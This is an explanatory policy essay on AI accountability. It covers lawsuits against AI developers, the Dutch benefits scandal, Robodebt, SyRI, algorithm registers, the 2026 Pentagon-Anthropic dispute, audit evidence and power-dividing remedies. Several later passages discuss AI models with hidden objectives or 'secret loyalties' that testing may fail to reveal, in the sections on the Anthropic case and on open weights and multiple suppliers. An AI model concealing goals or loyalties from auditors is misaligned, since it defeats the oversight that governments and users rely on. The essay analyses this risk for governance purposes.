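The complaint also calls this conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community.

Hacking is the easiest of the five to challenge in court, because specific laws forbid it and the companies have admitted to incidents. No California statute plainly forbids developing superintelligence. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling may help them, because it held that an organisation can meet this test if it spent resources countering the conduct. Private plaintiffs who win under this law can get a court order and the return of money taken from them, but not damages.

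A judge may hesitate to halt an industry based on its executives' predictions. Florida's request for outside oversight is more modest and would be easier to supervise, since judges already appoint monitors to check that companies follow court orders. The companies also face pressure from the opposite direction, as a separate lawsuit noted in Bot Mutiny accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

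| Action | What it seeks | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Documents and testimony | Still gathering evidence in late October 2026 |
| Florida against OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight | Motion pending in mid-November |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Financial penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can align them with human values | Filed in October |
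| Nonprofits against five companies | An end to development of the most advanced models | Filed on 12 November, with no ruling reported the next day |

Any of these cases could produce useful evidence even if it fails. Once a lawsuit survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question executives under oath. But companies often settle before trial and ask the court to keep the documents secret. A judge who approves a settlement could require the company to give the relevant records to a regulator that can act on them.

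## Apply the same steps when the state holds the power

A government agency can be harder to hold accountable than a company. Ministers can propose changes to the rules that bind it, it can plead secrecy, and people who distrust it still have to deal with it. Fines are also much less effective, because taxpayers pay them and the money usually goes back to the treasury. Governments do, however, answer to courts, parliaments and voters. These checks ended two large abuses, one in the Netherlands and one in Australia, but only after failing for years.

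### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and reclaims any excess later. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials got no explanation of a high score, so they couldn't tell whether the model was responding to signs of fraud or only to the applicant's lack of Dutch citizenship.

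The model helped choose whom to investigate, but the rules officials applied afterwards caused most of the harm. If parents couldn't document all their costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €12,000 and couldn't prove it had paid the last €300 of its own share could owe all of it back. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. Some investigations began without the model. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to hundreds of families because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud.

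By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some had lost their homes. More than 1,000 children from affected families went into care, though it is unclear how many would have gone anyway. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum total is about €1.2 billion.

Several people and institutions could have stopped this earlier. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate the families from the 2014 case. Managers did not follow her advice, and her memo stayed secret until 2020. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation in 2017 but could not force the authority to pay. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. Parliament had passed the strict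 law and demanded tougher action on fraud. Ministers later gave Parliament incomplete answers.

Most of the people who exposed the scandal were outside the system of official checks. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the families, had fought their case since 2014. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated, and two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, kept pressing for documents. Some parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

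The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary inquiry found "unprecedented injustice", and in January 2021 Mark Rutte's government resigned. But Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he stayed on as prime minister until 2024. People vote on many issues at once, so elections are an imprecise way to judge one abuse. Prosecutors decided not to bring charges. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, about 0.2 per cent of the minimum compensation bill. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

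### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler technology. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, and their benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the software divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

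This gives wrong answers for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone works for half the year at A$1,600 a fortnight, then loses the job and correctly claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$20,800 of wages over the year as A$800 a fortnight, which would cut the benefit by A$350. The software therefore calculates a debt of

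A$350 × 13 = A$4,550

although the person owes nothing. To disprove it, people sometimes had to find payslips from years earlier.

The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$2,000 each. Some lost much more. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that the agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the scheme was also linked to suicides.

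Officials had repeated chances to stop it:

- **2014:** Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be unlawful.
- **2015:** Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, as Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later found.
- **2017:** Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The ombudsman's report did not settle whether it was legal.
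- **2017:** A tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish these rulings.
- **2018:** An outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the scheme was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.

Legal aid lawyers eventually took the government to court. In November 2019 the government conceded that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student, was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. It later refunded the money and settled a class action for A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

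In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate (Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"*). The anti-corruption commission published its findings in March 2026, 11 years after the misleading Cabinet proposal. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission blamed failings in government departments for Morrison not realising that the advice he received was misleading.

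The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial. ACOSS (2026), the national welfare council, said the findings would be devastating for the victims. The rule against using such admissions protects people who have to answer questions, but it also means that an inquiry that compels testimony may establish the truth and make punishment impossible. Investigators should therefore collect documents and independent evidence before they question the people they may want to prosecute.

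Anyone with a calculator and a year of payslips could show that Robodebt's income averaging was wrong, and several lawyers did. They didn't need access to weights or training data. The scheme survived because officials hid advice against it and ignored adverse rulings, so better explanations of the software would have helped little. The Dutch model was harder to understand, but officials there also knew about the ruinous repayments for years.

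### The court that stopped SyRI

A Dutch court stopped another system without waiting for proof that it had harmed any individual. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let public bodies combine data on work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and other matters, and flagged people to investigate for possible fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and didn't have to tell people that the system had flagged them.

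Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to evade detection. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law had too few safeguards for such a large intrusion. It also could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

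The state lost the SyRI case partly because it would not explain how the system worked. In the benefits scandal, secrecy had instead hurt the families, who had to prove their innocence without their complete files. The government didn't appeal the SyRI judgment, and use of the system ended. The ruling struck down one law but did not ban risk profiling, and in 2024 the Dutch senate approved new data-sharing legislation that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

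### Registers and impact assessments

Public registers list the algorithms that agencies use, so journalists, lawyers and voters know what to ask about. Impact assessments are meant to find problems before an agency starts using a system. In Canada, a federal department that plans to automate a decision fills in a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the higher levels, outside experts must review the system and a person must make the final decision.

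Carrying out these rules has proved much harder than writing them:

| Country | Rule | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The government asks agencies to list important algorithms in a national register | In 2024 the Court of Audit found that only 5 per cent of 433 AI systems were listed, and that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half |
| United Kingdom | Central departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024 | They had published 33 by January 2025 |
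| Canada | Departments must publish an impact assessment before they automate a decision | They had published about 20 by spring 2024, when researchers counted 303 automated tools in the federal government |
| United States | Agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses | In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that only 5 of 20 agencies gave complete information |

The Canadian gap is smaller than it looks because many of the 303 tools don't make decisions about people or are older than the rule. As with New York's hiring law, nobody knows how many documents there should be. The Dutch figure is more useful because the Court of Audit first asked 70 government bodies what systems they used, then looked for those systems in the register. Other countries' auditors could copy this method. The Dutch register has grown considerably since then, but we can't tell from the number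 of entries what is missing.

The definition of AI in the EU's AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act. A register should cover any automated system that affects people's money, freedom or legal rights, even if its calculations are simple.

An impact assessment also depends on honest answers, which usually come from the department that wants the system. Officials willing to mislead Cabinet and an ombudsman could also have given misleading answers in an assessment. Governments could reduce this risk by having a separate body check a random sample of assessments against the underlying documents, including legal advice. They could also withhold money for a system until its assessment is public.

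### Explanations and appeals

European data protection law gives people some protection against decisions made solely by a machine, including rights to human review and to meaningful information about the logic involved. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an agency can say that an official made the decision. In the Dutch case, an official did check each selected application. The EU's top court narrowed the gap in 2023, ruling that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it added that people must get an explanation they can understand of the procedure actually used, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough.

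These rights help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to contest it. Paying a demand for A$2,000 may be cheaper than hiring a lawyer. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, published in March 2026, Australian MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

Robodebt also shows why individual appeals are not enough. People won before the tribunal, and the government cancelled their debts while sending the same faulty demands to others. A better law would require an agency that loses a case about a formula to appeal within a fixed time or correct every decision that used the formula. Until then, it should have to stop collecting the disputed debts.

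### Security and military use

All these tools are weaker when a government uses AI for security. The AI Act's exemption for military, defence and national security systems depends on what a system is for, so the law can cover a model when a benefits office uses it but not when an intelligence agency does. Police and border agencies are covered, but they register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see. The American list of government AI uses leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before it develops and fields them, but it doesn't normally publish those reviews.

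Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knows a targeting system's weaknesses can exploit them. But the need for secrecy doesn't rule out an audit, since sensitive findings can be withheld from the public. The Dutch oversight committee for the intelligence services can enter their premises, question their staff and look into their systems. It publishes its reports and puts secret details in a classified annex that selected members of parliament can read. This means an outside body judges the agencies, though the public still has to trust that body.

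### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a disagreement over military AI became unusually public because the supplier, Anthropic, went to court. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon nevertheless signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

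That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports an official's reply that both categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate individual uses with a company.

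On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, even though the second implied that the military could not do without it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. A few days later he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

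Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results:

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Struck down one designation | Upheld the other, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic's restrictions would disrupt operations |

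In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, the same official told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

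In Washington, the majority gave much more weight to what Anthropic might do in future. Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

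This disagreement is partly about evidence. Lin's finding concerned models that Anthropic had already delivered, while Katsas worried about how it might train the next ones. The experiments on hidden objectives suggest that testing might not reveal a well-concealed change, so his worry has some basis. But it applies to every company that trains a model, and in the San Francisco case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Anthropic differed in that the Pentagon said it didn't trust the company.

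On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

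The Pentagon has replaced Claude, turning to suppliers including OpenAI and Google. A Korean report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (Jeong, 2026), cites the BBC's finding that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, later than planned, because Claude was part of so many systems. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the military contractor's technology chief said the change had no operational impact. Palantir's own platform had run Claude, so the company has a reason to play down any disruption. Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government have been less hostile, and Amodei joined the White House's voluntary accord four days after losing in Washington.

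### Who should have the last word

Hegseth argued mainly that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but the public did not elect Amodei. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

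The first argument for the company is that it knows its product. If a drone's manufacturer says the drone can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, a responsible buyer should listen. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive branch usually decides for itself what the law allows and often keeps its reasoning secret. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology told the appeals court how broad a range of data defence agencies already collect and described the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT (2026)). In the extreme case, AI that obeys every order its operator calls lawful would make it easier for a head of state to seize power.

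Both sides can be right about different decisions. An elected government should decide what its forces do, and a company should be able to decide what it sells. If the company refuses, the government can buy from someone else, as it did. Punishing the company for refusing goes beyond choosing another supplier, because it discourages other suppliers from reporting that a use is unsafe. The Washington majority would answer that the designation was a precaution and not a punishment, so the full court's view of the evidence matters a great deal.

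Anthropic's refusal to remove its restrictions protected the public less than either side implied. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have struggled to discover a breach. The Pentagon could also look for a supplier with looser terms. Congress could set limits that bind every supplier and every future administration, or openly permit the disputed uses and answer to voters for it. Congress would also have to give inspectors with security clearance access to the logs, because a ban on mass surveillance would do little if only the agency doing the surveillance could check whether it complied.

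## Judge whether power has shifted, and what else could divide it

Events that the people in power would have preferred to avoid are better evidence that an accountability policy is working than the number of audits finished or inspectors admitted. Supporters of a policy often rely on these counts, which can rise every year even if the people in power do exactly what they would have done anyway.

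### Signs that a policy has worked

Three signs are fairly easy to observe:

- The power-holder changed or gave up something it wanted to keep.
- People it had harmed obtained redress, such as money or a corrected decision.
- A forum used its powers even though the power-holder resisted.

The end of SyRI shows the first and third signs, because the Dutch government defended the system in court and had to give it up. Gender Shades barely shows the first, because the audited companies fixed faults that had made their products worse but kept their power over the people whose faces they analysed.

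These signs don't prove that the policy caused the change. A company may drop a product because it was losing money. An evaluator can check the dates and internal documents, or compare the company with similar ones that faced no audit.

These signs also don't show when deterrence has worked. If executives never build a secret model because they expect an inspector to find it, there will be no concession, victim or dispute. An auditor could look for this restraint by asking which projects the company's reviewers changed or stopped, and why. If reviewers at a large developer have stopped nothing in three years, either nobody proposed anything doubtful or the review is too weak.

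Even a clear success in one case may not change the balance of power. To check, an evaluator could fill in the six rows of the AI Power Disparity Index before a policy starts and again a few years later. If a hospital would have needed nine months to replace its AI supplier before the policy but needs only three weeks afterwards, the supplier has lost much of its power over the hospital, even if it never made a threat. A legislature should choose such measures when it passes the law, so that nobody can later pick the ones that make the policy look good.

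### How often audits lead to consequences

The broadest evidence comes from Birhane and colleagues, who reviewed 341 academic audits published between 2018 and 2022. They went through the proceedings of seven computing conferences and searched two larger collections of papers for words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". They left out general science journals, economics and sociology. Outside universities, they examined selected audits and organisations in journalism, campaigning, government, law and consulting.

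They counted almost any effect as an impact, including press coverage of a neglected harm. Even so, they judged concrete results such as recalls, redesigns and new rules "fairly uncommon". They didn't count how many audits led to consequences, so their review doesn't give a success rate. An academic paper's effects may also take years to appear.

Many academic auditors didn't ask for consequences. Among papers that audited products, models or algorithms, 32.5 per cent of abstracts mentioned bias and only 14 per cent mentioned accountability.

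Birhane and colleagues found more results outside universities:

- **Journalists:** After investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, the US Justice Department made Facebook stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements, and an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants was abolished.
- **Campaigners:** The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against cuts that an algorithm had made to support for people with developmental disabilities.
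- **Lawyers:** Foxglove, a British non-profit firm, helped end a Home Office algorithm for sorting visa applications and another that set school-leavers' exam grades.
- **Regulators:** Britain's Information Commissioner fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

Consultants' audits had the least visible effect, partly because much of the work is confidential. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit some of its tools and decided what the audit would cover. HireVue stopped using facial analysis only after a privacy group had complained to the FTC. Critics also accused the company of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis.

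The comparison probably makes journalists and campaigners look more effective than they are. Birhane and colleagues collected academic papers systematically, but for the other fields they chose prominent organisations, whose successes are easy to find. A fairer comparison would include newspaper investigations that changed nothing.

Effective audits tended to name a particular company or system, make specific demands and reach people who could act on them. The auditors' relationship with the people harmed also mattered a great deal. It mattered less whether the auditors worked inside or outside the company, or whether the audit came before or after release. Several successful audits also depended on a body that could compel a change, such as the court in Idaho or the Justice Department. An auditor should therefore know before starting who could act on a bad result.

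### The case against relying on audits

Birhane and colleagues list the concentration of corporate power among the harms that audits may not be able to address. Other critics go further and argue that audits can protect the powerful.

An audit can make a doubtful system look respectable. The AI Now Institute argued in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that companies can absorb audits as a cost of doing business, because the rules require inspections and documents but rarely forbid anything. By then Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and others had launched their own auditing tools. The institute cited Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald's warning that such work distracts from a more basic question: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

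Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a similar argument about auditing in general in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Organisations that expect an audit reorganise their work to produce records an auditor can check. Auditors then examine the system of controls more than the work itself, and everyone may feel reassured even though nobody has looked at what matters. The Illinois audit of AI developers fits this description closely because the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework.

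Bogdanor writes in *In checking, we trust* that Power concluded more auditing was unlikely to produce more transparency or democracy. Managers' concern with value for money had partly displaced accountability to voters. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers later critics with a model of how the audit trail itself shapes an organisation.

This danger depends on what an auditor is allowed to conclude. The AI Now Institute itself contrasts broad audits with regulators' inspections for a specific breach. For example, Australia's competition regulator examined the algorithm that ranked hotel offers on the website Trivago, and a court later fined the company A$44.7 million for misleading customers. Because a company can fail such an inspection, passing one is some evidence of compliance. The institute also sees promise in "governance audits", which document who designs,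 manages and oversees an algorithm. A regulator could also require every audit report to list the questions the auditor was not allowed to investigate, which would make it harder for a company to present a test of accuracy as approval of its whole business.

Information may also do little for people who have no power to use it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency. Exposure shames only people who are vulnerable to it, and if nothing changes, the public may just become more cynical. A company can release so many documents that nobody finds the important ones. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. That audience is often researchers who have little money and depend on the company's cooperation. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were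 studying political advertisements on Facebook.

These are good reasons to give the audience more power, but the information is still useful. In the Idaho case, the claimants needed both the state's formula and a court that could act on it. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. After a judge made the state disclose it, the claimants could show how unreliable it was, and in 2016 the court ruled that the state had violated their right to due process.

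Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), objects instead that punishing whoever is responsible for a bad system doesn't change who decides whether to build the next one. In Kentucky, officials withdrew an error-prone program for detecting welfare fraud, but social work remained automated and less skilled. Perhaps no individual was to blame for that. Experts and standards bodies settle many questions about AI among themselves, and the public rarely gets to decide whether a field such as child protection should use it at all.

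In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that rules about how people use AI often take effect after companies have made the design choices that concentrate power. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. They don't claim that AI is a person, but a company could still use the idea to blame an AI system for decisions the company made.

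Bogiatzis-Gibbons is right that people can keep control over AI even when they are held accountable, but also calls accountability essential because it encourages better conduct and identifies someone to answer for an injustice. An accountability forum can also decide whether a system should be used at all, if the law lets it. For example, a regulator that must approve a child-protection program can refuse to, but one that may only check the program's error rate has to accept its use.

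Finally, compliance costs may strengthen the largest companies. Europe's data protection law offers a partial test. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Both changes faded overall by the end of the year but persisted among advertising suppliers.

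Customers may leave a small supplier because they think a famous company is a safer choice. Exemptions for small firms and a levy on compute won't prevent this, so a regulator should also track market shares after a new rule takes effect.

### Remedies that divide power

Accountability makes those in power answer for their decisions. Other remedies would leave them fewer decisions to make or give other people a way to refuse.

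| Remedy | What it would do | Main cost | Does it need audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Limit one company's control over its rivals and suppliers | Years of litigation, and perhaps less investment | Yes, to check that companies obey the orders |
| Public compute | Let universities, auditors and small firms work without renting from large companies | Billions of dollars, and more power for the government | Yes, of who gets the chips and why |
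| Open weights | Let anyone keep, run and study a model | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Not for access, but testing for hidden behaviour must come before release |
| Several government suppliers | Let a government replace a supplier or survive its failure | Duplicated work, and more models to check | Yes, of each model and of the suppliers' independence |
| A public say | Let affected people decide where AI may be used | Time, money and slower decisions | Yes, to check that organisations follow the decisions |

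**Antitrust.** In 2025, the AI Now Institute proposed banning the largest cloud companies from investing in or partnering with AI companies that compete with them. The US Justice Department first sought a similar restriction in its search case against Google, then revised it. A ban would stop Google from being Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor at once. But it would cut off money and chips to some of Google's strongest challengers, so a badly timed ban could help Google.

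Breaking up a company is more direct but might not go far enough. If a court had split ChatGPT in May 2026 into two assistants with 23 per cent of users each, the HHI would have fallen by

46² − (2 × 23²) = 1,058

to about 2,000, which American agencies would still call highly concentrated. Antitrust is also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. The order makes Google share some search data with rivals and sets up a technical committee to help enforce it, so this remedy also depends on inspection.

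Antitrust law can conflict with cooperation on safety. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that frontier developers call it the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The White House accord approves regular meetings among them to set standards, and Austin compares this approval to "a soft antitrust waiver". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a body to coordinate tests and incident reports, modelled on the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the brokers' body, but no regulator oversees the new one. Rivals should be able to share safety findings, but a regulator should attend their meetings to make sure they don't also divide up customers or agree on prices.

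A government can provide public compute by buying chips and lending them to people who would otherwise depend on a large company. The scale is still small. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Together they provide less than 0.5 per cent of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The European Union plans centres with about 100,000 chips each. Renting that many chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.75 billion a year. A centre of that size would have plenty of compute for testing other people's models, but not enough for universities to keep up with a leading developer.

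Public compute also gives officials a new favour to grant. A minister could deny chips to researchers who criticise the government. An independent panel should therefore allocate the chips and publish its decisions. Auditors should compare those decisions with the record of who used the chips.

**Open weights** give auditors white-box access without anyone's permission, besides freeing users from the developer's later decisions. But attackers get the same access and can remove the model's safeguards. The developer can also stop publishing its newest models at any time, leaving everyone else with old ones. Open weights would have done little for the Houston teachers, because their employer would still have chosen how to use the scores.

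An open model can also have secret loyalties. If millions of people download it before anyone discovers the loyalty, the developer can't make them all delete it, so a powerful open model needs a more careful audit before release than one its developer can withdraw.

**Several suppliers.** Using several suppliers protects a government against the failure or disloyalty of any one of them. Suppose each supplier's model has an independent 10 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty to someone else. If an army uses one supplier, the chance that all its AI is compromised is 10 per cent. With three suppliers, that chance falls to 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one model is compromised rises to

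1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

A disloyal minority can win if everyone else does nothing, so the army must also make sure that its other systems would resist. The suppliers may not be independent if they rent from the same cloud company or train on each other's models, so an auditor would have to check for these ties.

A second supplier also makes penalties more credible. The AI Now Institute wants governments to stop buying AI from companies that repeatedly break the law, but they can realistically do that only if another company can do the work. The institute also recommends making companies delete models trained on data they obtained improperly. The FTC has already required this of Everalbum, a photo app, and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The company loses a model it wanted to keep, but an inspector has to confirm that no copies remain.

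### A public say in decisions

Even when companies compete, executives and officials still decide what AI is for. Austin objects that they do so in private meetings, and cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In another poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The polls are good evidence that people want more caution, but they don't show what a particular rule should say.

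Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes two levels of democratic control. The weaker covers only governments' own use of AI. Citizens must know that each system exists, legislation must specifically authorise its use, and a body independent of the executive must enforce the law. The model for this body is the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen's "control power", a separate branch of government that could audit agencies, censure or impeach officials, and order corrections. Taiwan adopted a version called the Control Yuan. Other countries could create an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can remove only for good cause. Requiring specific legislation might have stopped Robodebt, because ministers would have had to defend income averaging in Parliament before using it.

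The stronger level also covers private companies. A national citizens' assembly would set the general purposes for which AI may be used, and other bodies would make binding rules for particular fields. For example, a body for elderly care might include older people, care-home managers, their staff and people who look after relatives at home. It could decide whether a care home may use AI to monitor residents, but it wouldn't choose the software's accuracy measure.

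The obvious objections are that this would slow innovation and that ordinary people don't know enough about AI. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that the public would leave most technical decisions to others, and that members could question experts who disagree with one another. The national assembly would meet only at intervals to avoid competing with parliament. Deciding who counts as affected is harder, and members with spare time or a company's backing might dominate. Paying members and choosing many of them by lottery would help.

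Participation without power can become a public relations exercise. In 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy. The government weakened or dropped many of them, and the citizens later rated its response 3.3 out of 10. Some people already have more leverage over AI companies because data centres need land, water and electricity. The AI Now Institute reports that local activism led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. It also wants councils of affected people to have a say in whether an organisation uses an AI system at all.

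Such a council would still need independent inspectors to check the software and its logs. If the council voted against AI monitoring in a care home, the managers might keep the system running under another name, or a supplier might add the same feature in a software update, and residents probably couldn't tell.
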